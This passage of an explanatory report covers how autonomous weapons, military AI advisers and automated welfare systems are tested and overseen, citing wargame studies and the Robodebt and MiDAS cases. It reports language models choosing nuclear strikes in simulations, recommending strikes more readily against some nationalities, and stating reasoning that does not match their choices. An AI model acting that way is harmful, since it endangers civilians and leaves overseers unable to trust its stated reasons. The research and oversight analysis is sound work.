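If the transponder's failure rate is below 1 in 100 and the classifier's is below 1 in 1,000, the product is below 1 in 100,000. Testers could get lucky on either part, so they need slightly longer clean records to be 95% confident in both together. They need about 370 working transponders in a row and 3,700 clean trials of the classifier, for a total of about 4,100 trials instead of 300,000.

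The second part has to be about aircraft whose transponders have really failed. A helicopter with battle damage may trail smoke, and one that has lost electrical power may have no lights. If testers use undamaged helicopters with the transponder switched off, they will measure the wrong thing, and the product could be far too low.

The rest of the case covers the conditions on which this arithmetic depends:

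| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The gun fires without approval only in dry weather | Engineers tested a rain sensor that locks it | A dirty or broken sensor |
| Transponders fail on fewer than 1 in 100 approaches | Flight records | A new type of aircraft |
| The classifier gives a high score to fewer than 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft with failed transponders | 3,700 clean trials | An update, or smoke |
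| The commander will learn if errors increase | Staff investigate every shot and a sample of cases where the gun held fire | Too few staff |
| The base can switch the gun off | Another weapon covers the same area | An attack that disables that weapon first |

Some of these claims need little statistical testing because engineers can inspect a clock, a counter or a lock and show that it works. The trials can then focus on the classifier, whose decision rule nobody can read. The commander can also use the table to see what to recheck after a change. If the supplier updates the classifier, the third claim needs new evidence, but the claim about the rain sensor doesn't.

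An assurance case can still be wrong, and a missing claim is harder to spot than a weak one. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado could have tried a second identification code, but nobody had loaded the codes. Someone writing an assurance case for the Patriot might easily have listed the second code as a safeguard without asking who would load it. The people who write the case usually want the system approved, so they have little reason to look for such gaps. Someone outside the project has to read it, with enough time and knowledge to find the gaps and enough authority to refuse approval.

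### Why a narrower job needs less proof

A system's operating envelope determines how many conditions the tests have to cover. A drone that may fly in four kinds of weather, by day or night, over five kinds of terrain has 40 combinations to test. Testing each to a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 120,000 trials without a failure. If its owners allow it to fly only over desert, in clear weather and by day, they need 3,000. The 40 combinations have much in common, so engineers can often argue that a result for one carries over to another, but they then have to defend that argument.

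Using a system less often also lowers the standard it has to meet. If a gun encounters 100 friendly aircraft a year and wrongly fires on 1 in 1,000, it makes one such mistake every ten years on average. If an army deploys the same gun so widely that it encounters 100,000 a year, the error rate must be one in a million to achieve the same result, and showing that takes three million trials without an error.

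The drawback of limiting the system to the conditions it was tested in is that it can't help elsewhere. Commanders will be under pressure to use it elsewhere anyway, on the grounds that it has worked well so far. If they want to use it in new conditions, they should test it there first.

### What the Pentagon requires

The US directive on autonomous weapons, which the White House told the Pentagon to update in 2026, addresses two of these problems. As the Congressional Research Service quotes it, testers must show that weapons work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". If the system's operating state changes, for example because it has learned from new data, it must be tested again.

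The directive sets no acceptable failure rate or minimum number of trials. That is reasonable, since a gun at sea and a drone over a town need different standards, but it leaves each programme to decide how much evidence is enough. Its retesting rule is also triggered by a change in the system, but a classifier can become less accurate without being changed, for example because the enemy has repainted its vehicles or winter has come, and nobody will notice unless someone is monitoring it.

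In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) looked for instructions on how much testing justifies trust in the Pentagon's rules for buying software. They invented two programmes, one using AI to recommend targets and one using ordinary software to plan fuel-efficient flights, and took both through the planning stage on paper. At each step they asked whether the official documents gave the programme's staff clear guidance, partial guidance or no useful guidance.

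The rules were consistently good on general cybersecurity and on building software in separate parts. They covered poorly, or not at all, how to manage training data, how to trace a model's origins, when to retrain it and what to do if its performance declines. Extra guidance documents fill some of the gaps, but staff have to find them and work out how they apply. Lugo and Davis recommend a special route for AI within the existing process.

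Their method depends on their reading of the documents, and a capable programme office may do more than the documents require. Still, these gaps affect whether test results are meaningful, because an office that doesn't record which data went into each version of a model can't tell which version passed.

### Ten projects and three members of staff

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, counts 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance data and support tactical decisions.

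KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results:

| Answer | Officials, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets | 4 |
| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

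Finding risks is the purpose of testing, so the six who had found them are not necessarily the worrying ones. It would be more useful to know why the other four had not. Some projects were at an early stage, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that a majority had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives a slightly stronger account of the second result, reporting that none of those four projects' requirements matched the tenets.

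The tenets come from a 2021 memo, and the director of the review told NPR that they are not binding rules. Ten selected projects also can't show what share of all 378 have the same problems. But even in so small a group, it matters that the three officials didn't know about monitoring. Without monitoring, their teams may never learn that conditions no longer match the tests, and an assurance case that relies on spotting a rise in errors would have no evidence to support it.

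The department's Responsible AI Division, whose job includes building trust through testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. That is one person for every 126 uses of AI, although the individual services and agencies are supposed to do most of the work. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council where the services could share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that period.

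GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during a reorganisation.

Weapons testing more broadly has similar weaknesses. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* describes another GAO review, which compared the Pentagon's policies with the practice of companies that develop complex products quickly. Those companies involve testers early, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's software policies included some of this, but its policies for the programmes that take most of its weapons spending largely did not. Of GAO's 13 recommendations, the department accepted seven and partly accepted five. The Navy rejected the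 other, which would have required its test plans to include continuous user feedback, saying its policy already covered this.

In a January 2026 speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a reason for not letting such steps slow the department down, saying that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". For some systems, he is probably right. A base under daily drone attack may be better off with a gun that has passed 20 trials than with none. But the department can't know that a system's grave mistakes will do less harm than the delay until someone has tested it enough to estimate how often it will make them.

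## Language models as advisers in war and crisis

Advice in a crisis is harder to test than a gun because there is no agreed right answer. If a general asks a language model how to respond to a naval blockade, the model may recommend any combination of talks, a convoy, a cyberattack or a threat, and experts will disagree about which is best. Armed forces already use these models, as the US military did during the war with Iran. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that models may still shape the assessments and options that leaders see.

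### Putting limits on advice

One way to limit an AI adviser is to make it choose from a fixed list of options. Jensen and colleagues, who work at the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, did this to make models' answers easy to compare. On arms control, a model could choose only whether or not to cooperate. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and each time proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A fixed list prevents wild advice, but it can also exclude advice that a good diplomat would give.

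An organisation could instead forbid the model to advise on certain subjects. Touchent (2026) found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that several models refuse to say whether a country should launch a nuclear strike. All nine models in the study answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic board game. A staff college that runs wargames would want those answers, so the ban would have to allow games but still cover a real crisis described as a game.

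### The 2024 simulations

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, used a single model to run all eight nations in each simulation. On each of 14 turns, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three situations (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack), or 150 simulations in total. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

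No model's score fell by a statistically significant amount in any situation, and some scores jumped by more than half in a single turn. From the neutral start, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. The model also launched about one nuclear strike per simulation, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear strikes for about 7% of its actions.

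Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. Jensen and colleagues make the weaker claim that the models' responses "can be" more aggressive.

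These results are out of date because developers have replaced all of these models. GPT-4 and Claude 2 looked fairly restrained, but their successors did not in Payne's games.

### Nuclear crisis games between newer models

Payne, a professor at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. If a side chose a nuclear-level action, an "accident" had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one.

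At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing.

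Other accounts differ. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the 95% as threats of nuclear strikes, and Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75%, which is close to the average for a single player. Payne's own figure may be too high, because he counts every choice at or above the level of limited nuclear use, and some of the higher options are threats.

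GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models, usually by holding back while its opponents escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight games. An armed force that had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it cautious. Payne cannot be sure that the deadline caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

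### How far the game decides the result

GPT-5.2 also took part in the two other nuclear studies.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 reached or recommended nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Crisis with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | Told to win, against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 93% to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice from a menu of five | Under 2% of answers |

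The rates are not strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one in a single question. Still, the results differ enough that someone could cite one study to call GPT-5.2 hawkish and another to call it dovish.

Some of these designs reward escalation. In Payne's game, the side that escalates further gains territory, and a large enough lead wins, so conceding nearly always loses territory. Touchent deliberately made launching the winning move to test whether a model would still hold back.

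In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a different result from Payne's when they let two nuclear-armed AI players in a border dispute set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when that side had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't know whether the objective or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's games.

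Payne responds to the charge of priming by pointing out that each model played both sides, and that the models behaved very differently with the same Cold War background. This is a good answer to the worry that the models were imitating the Cold War, but it does not address the scoring, which rewarded escalation for all three. Rivera and colleagues reply more convincingly that a model advising a real military will also get goals and background from its users. A commander always has an objective, so it would not be reassuring to learn that models are peaceful only when they have no objective.

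Newer models are also sensitive to how a prompt is framed. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) used a dispute over Greenland to test eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, and an appeal to norms strongly reduced escalation. The study counted harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, as well as military moves.

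### Fiction and human players

A model may act more recklessly if it treats the crisis as fiction. Rivera and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and by not mentioning a simulation. A model could still have guessed that it was in one, since the nations were named after colours. Payne used invented countries, and Touchent called the task a game. None of these studies can show how a model would advise a real headquarters, where it would have real maps and reports.

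Human players also escalate in wargames. League and Dawson note that wargames push people towards action in a way real life does not. Rivera and colleagues reply that people in similar games have tended to be more cautious than their models were. The comparison by Lamparth and colleagues supports this, but it tested older models. Jensen and colleagues collected no expert answers, so their results can't show whether today's models are more aggressive than the officers they would advise.

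Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between models give information about models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That is a good reason not to use the games to predict wars, but they are still relevant to a commander choosing a model as an adviser, who wants to know how the model behaves.

Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and much less has been written about accepting defeat. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the 2024 simulations, said of the models' poor grasp of de-escalation, "We don't really know why that is" (Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*).

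### Asking the same question again

Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the country and the wording. They asked each version five times, changing only the order of the options between runs, and collected about 380,000 answers. On nuclear escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

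Suppose a model recommends threatening an enemy in 80% of runs and attacking in 20%. Two officers at a headquarters who each ask once will get different advice 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and neither will know from a single answer that the model's advice varies. The headquarters can find out by asking the question many times, but the most frequent answer is not necessarily the best one. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

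*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found the same problem without a menu of options. When five older models answered in their own words, their advice varied in substance as well as phrasing.

Models also change their advice depending on which countries are involved. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This may be partly sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. The pattern is harder to defend in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to decide whether to save 1,000 civilians on its own side by a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Iranian and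 in none of 32 when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. A blogger's test with so few runs is weak evidence, but an army could easily repeat it before buying a model.

The language used can also affect whether a model launches. In Touchent's evenly balanced scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. In a scenario where it was already winning, it launched in 40% of English runs. When Touchent added an instruction to write all its analysis in English, which is unrelated to strategy, the rate rose to 93%. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%. Five of the nine models showed no language effect, but they launched in most runs in either language.

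### Whether the reasons explain the advice

An officer can catch bad advice by reading the model's reasons only if those reasons are connected to its choice. Payne made his models write their assessment before choosing, so they could not invent it afterwards, but their choices did not always match their assessments. Claude once wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 described its worsening position accurately but kept holding back.

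Touchent found a closer match between the model's reasoning and its choices. In the English runs where Claude Sonnet was already winning, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. But the model produces its reasoning and its decision together, so Touchent cannot tell whether the moral argument caused the restraint. The change after an instruction to reason in Japanese is better evidence that reasoning affects the choice, although it does not show that the stated reason was the real one.

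An officer can check some of the reasons in a language model's advice, such as a claim that the enemy is moving missiles, but not others, such as a claim that backing down would damage the country's credibility.

### Would a human adviser correct it?

In the simulations by Rivera, Payne and Touchent, the model's choices took effect without human review. Jensen and colleagues leave whether models change human decisions to future research. The results from the West Point cadets may not apply to advice on a decision such as a blockade, because the cadets could check the advice against a picture of an aircraft and an officer would have no such picture.

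Researchers could measure how a model's advice affects officers' decisions by giving two groups the same crisis and showing only one group the model's recommendation. If 20% of unaided officers chose force, and 35% did so after a model recommended it, the recommendation would have raised the share choosing force by 15 percentage points. The researchers would need about 140 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that large. A third group should see a deliberately bad recommendation, because the first two groups can't show whether officers reject poor advice.

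### The case for a machine adviser

Rivera and colleagues list the usual arguments for using language models as advisers. A model can process more information than a staff can, it works faster, and it may be less emotional. The first is a good argument for having a model search and summarise reports. Speed helps less in a crisis that lasts for days, when leaders can wait an hour for their staff. Lack of emotion may be a disadvantage. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

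The evidence is more favourable to uses in which a person can check the output or ignore it without much harm. Panda and Reddie recommend using models to write wargame scenarios, help players think through an enemy's likely responses and find patterns in debrief notes, though they did not test these uses. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game that went further by having ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives in a crisis near Svalbard.

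Inconsistency can even help when staff want ideas. If a model produces a useful option in only 20% of runs, there is an 89% chance that the option will appear at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The officers then have to recognise it, which is easier than thinking of it. A model can also list ways a plan might fail. A good objection may save the operation, and staff lose only a few minutes on a foolish one.

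Summaries, forecasts and lists of options from models still carry risks. A summary can leave out a crucial report, so staff should check a sample of summaries against the originals. Forecasts can be wrong in the same direction as advice. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on the war with Iran as it unfolded. The models sensibly rated nuclear use very unlikely, but some overestimated the chance that Iran would leave its non-proliferation commitments. Lists of options can include extreme choices. The models tested by Jensen and colleagues chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of their answers on escalation, and a leader who often sees such a threat listed may come to regard it as routine. Staff can reduce this risk by writing their own options first.

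The evidence does not support letting a model choose among uses of force, or giving its choice much weight. Better results could change that. A model would have to give nearly the same recommendation when someone repeats, rewords or translates the question, and change its advice when the facts change. Its answers would also need to compare well with experts' answers on the same scenarios. In a trial, officers using the model would have to make better decisions than officers without it, as judged by experts who didn't know which officers had used it. Famous crises would make poor test cases because the model's training data probably includes how they ended.

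## Automated government decisions and the duty of human review

Automation can go wrong even with benefit claims, which look well suited to it. The law sets who gets how much, so a claim usually has a right answer, whereas experts can disagree about how to respond to a naval blockade. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used software to claim supposed overpayments from about 433,000 people. The central calculation in the scheme, known as Robodebt, was a division that any clerk could do by hand. The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for these debts, according to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

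### How Robodebt worked

Australia pays benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to the benefits agency, while employers report what they paid to the tax office, often as one figure for a whole year. The agency had compared the two sets of figures for years. It used to select about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, and an officer would read each one, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details.

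Robodebt removed most of this work. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, described the new process in an overview that appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023):

1. Software found a difference between what the employer and the recipient had reported.
2. The agency sent the recipient a letter asking for an explanation online.
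3. If the recipient didn't reply, didn't explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
4. If the averaged income was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment.
5. The agency claimed the money back, with a possible 10% penalty, by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds or sending debt collectors.

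Previously an officer had to establish the debt, but now the recipient had to disprove it. Some recipients had to show what they had earned five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. The agency deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online.

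Many people never answered. The agency used old addresses, and in its 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. If that rate had held for the 866,857 discrepancies the government planned to pursue, the agency would have used averaging for about 520,000 of them because nobody replied. The agency had chosen to treat silence as grounds for a debt by default. By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online scheme had debts based on averaging.

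### The error on one person

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of Australia's financial year, then loses her job and draws benefits until June. Under this example's invented rules, the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar a recipient earns above $100 in that fortnight.

Her employer reports $13,000 for the year. The software divides it by 26 fortnights and gets $500.

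| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $600 | $600 − 0.5 × ($500 − $100) = $400 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $5,200 |
| Benefit she received | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Debt | $0 | $2,600 |

With the 10% penalty, the agency would demand $2,860 from a woman who reported everything correctly and owes nothing. She could even cause the debt by logging in and truthfully confirming that she had earned $13,000 that year, because the software would then average that amount without having warned her.

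Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked for this woman if her employer had reported the dates of her job. But people who need benefits often have casual or seasonal work, so the method was least reliable for the people the government applied it to.

Testing only whether the program followed its rule would not have revealed the problem, because the program would have divided $13,000 by 26 correctly every time. The rule was simple, readable by anyone, and set in advance. Those qualities make a limit easy to enforce, but they don't ensure that it is correct. This rule was wrong and unlawful because Australian law bases the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

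### Why it lasted four years

In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation, but by early March the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. The proposal avoided the legal question by not mentioning averaging and by falsely claiming that the way the agency assessed income would not change.

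In September 2016 the agency went from a limited release with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week, without having properly evaluated the pilots. Its officers used to review 20,000 files in a year. By January 2017 the newspapers were full of stories about people with plainly wrong debts, and the Royal Commission thought the government should have dropped or drastically revised the scheme then.

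Several institutions outside the agency could have stopped the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined it in 2017. Officials gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging and, when he pressed them, an untrue explanation of why the 2014 advice no longer applied. His report concluded that the system produced accurate debts, and ministers then cited the report as proof that their critics were wrong.

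Members of an appeals tribunal spotted the error and cancelled individual debts, because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. The agency corrected those cases but went on averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. In August 2018 a law firm also concluded in draft advice that averaging was unlawful, but officials never had the advice finalised.

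In 2019, two people took their cases to the Federal Court, which finally forced the government to seek advice from its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General. He advised that averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt, and the government stopped relying on it alone that November. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### Repayment and blame

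The government had claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars and recovered about $751 million from some 381,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower. The government promised to refund what it had recovered and cancel the rest, and settled a class action for a further $112 million. The judge who approved that settlement in 2021 called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration", but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful.

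The Royal Commission's hearings produced more evidence, and its 2023 report found dishonesty and collusion to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) explains that two claimants challenged the first settlement because the people who accepted it had not seen this evidence. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026, with another $475 million in compensation.

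About 125,000 people registered to share this money. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, roughly the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements. Most of that cost therefore seems to be money the government had no right to claim. After the litigation funder's share and other deductions, an average of about $3,200 is left for each registered claimant. The proposed fixed payments for people who had repaid debts were only $750 to $1,750, with larger sums possible for those who could prove a serious loss or injury. Lawyers expect to start paying those individual claims in mid-2028, twelve years after the mass letters began.

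In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017 (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). Few human overseers have the Ombudsman's powers and time to investigate, yet he relied on information from the department he was checking.

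### Michigan's fraud system

The US state of Michigan had made a similar mistake. In October 2013 it began using software called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefits. Claimants described its method in a lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, which a federal appeals court considered in 2019. They said the software spread the quarterly earnings reported by an employer evenly over the weeks of the quarter and flagged anyone who had reported earning less in a given week. It then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the person did not answer within ten days, the system made a finding of fraud.

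MiDAS went further than Robodebt by inferring the intent required for fraud from a data mismatch or a claimant's failure to respond. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum, plus interest.

Michigan reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without staff and found that 93% were wrong. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article by Robert Charette in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that the state had by then found errors in 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings and in 44% of about 22,600 in which staff had played some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so their involvement may not explain the whole difference. Even if it does, human review that leaves 44% of fraud findings wrong is a poor safeguard.

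Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for the violation of their right to due process, and the state agreed to pay a further $20 million.

### The European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. In the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards.

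The word "solely" in Article 22 could be as weak a test as it is in the US Department of Homeland Security's policy, since a person's signature might be enough to get round it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise neither company would have to answer for the decision under Article 22.

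If courts apply this reasoning to benefits offices, Article 22 would still apply when an official approves a debt calculated by averaging without examining it. But the ruling concerned loans, and courts will have to decide how strongly an official must rely on a score before Article 22 applies.

Article 22 would probably have covered Robodebt, since it applies to any automated processing of personal data, however simple. But it would not have guaranteed that the rule used to calculate debts was correct. A parliament could authorise income averaging and provide a right to human review, and the hypothetical woman could still be assessed as if she had earned $500 in a fortnight when she earned nothing.

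### Article 14, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the people who build and use "high-risk" AI. The category includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Article 14 sets out the duty of human oversight:

| Clause | What it requires | In a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use | Staff can see the evidence as well as a score |
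| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | Staff look for harm to claimants as well as lost money |
| 3 | Measures match the risk, the autonomy and the context; the developer builds them in or specifies them for the user | Stopping a payment gets more review than changing an address |
| 4(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits and detect anomalies | They know that it cannot handle irregular work |
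| 4(b) | They remain aware of automation bias | Training covers the habit of agreeing |
| 4(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | They know what a score of 70 means |
| 4(d) | They can disregard, override or reverse it in any particular case | They can cancel a debt |
| 4(e) | They can interrupt the system so that it stops safely | They can halt a batch of letters without halting payments |
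| 5 | At least two competent people separately verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions | Not usually relevant |

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together these articles cover much of what an overseer needs, but clause 4 only requires that overseers be *able* to do these things. An office could formally comply by providing a good screen layout and a training course, even if its staff approve every recommendation. The Act does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

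These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The Act might not have covered Robodebt. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing a yearly income by 26. The exclusion makes sense if the worry is about opaque models, since an official can read and correct a written rule, but some of the officials who read Robodebt's rule defended it for years. An agency could even replace a well-tested classifier with a crude formula to avoid the duty of oversight.

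### The American memorandum

US federal agencies follow *M-25-21*, a memorandum the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. That test is close to the one in the SCHUFA ruling.

For such uses, agencies have to:

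- test the system before deployment and assess its likely impact;
- monitor it for declining performance and harm;
- train the staff who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- seek feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had a year to comply and were to stop any high-impact use that still fell short. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if meeting it would unacceptably hinder critical operations. The memorandum also leaves out systems that follow only human-written rules, the same gap as in the European Act.

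Testing and monitoring are the most valuable items on the list because they can show that a rule is wrong for thousands of people at once, while an appeal usually concerns one person. In a hypothetical case, an agency sends 10,000 debt notices, of which 3,000 are wrong. If one in ten of the people wrongly charged appeals and 80% of them win, the agency corrects 240 debts and keeps demanding the other 2,760. If officers had thoroughly checked 200 random cases before the agency sent any notices, they would have found about 60 wrong ones and could have stopped all 3,000. A small team would need only a few weeks for that check.

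### Assessors who could not overrule

Australia has since built a system that keeps a trained person in the process but denies that person the power to override the result, which is described in clause 4(d) of the European Act. An older person who wants publicly funded care at home meets a professional assessor, who enters their answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the level of funding, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that on 1 November 2025 assessors lost the power to override either result, and a senator asked health officials what the assessors were for.

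Aged Care Guide reports that the tool was never trialled before its launch. It also reports that when people asked for a review of the outcome, reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or cancelled 132, while 215 people withdrew and 102 requests had no legal standing. Reviewers changed or cancelled 59% of the decisions they ruled on. This shows that some decisions needed correcting, but it is not the tool's overall error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely to have a bad decision.

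On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the health department's administration of the system was unreasonable. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his view that the department did not understand "key components of the legal framework it created". Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that one family had complained that their mother, who has a progressive neurological illness, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The investigation did not measure whether the tool's results were clinically sound, so how often it is wrong remains unknown. The Ombudsman wants an independent review to find out, and a change in the law to let assessors override the tool in appropriate circumstances.

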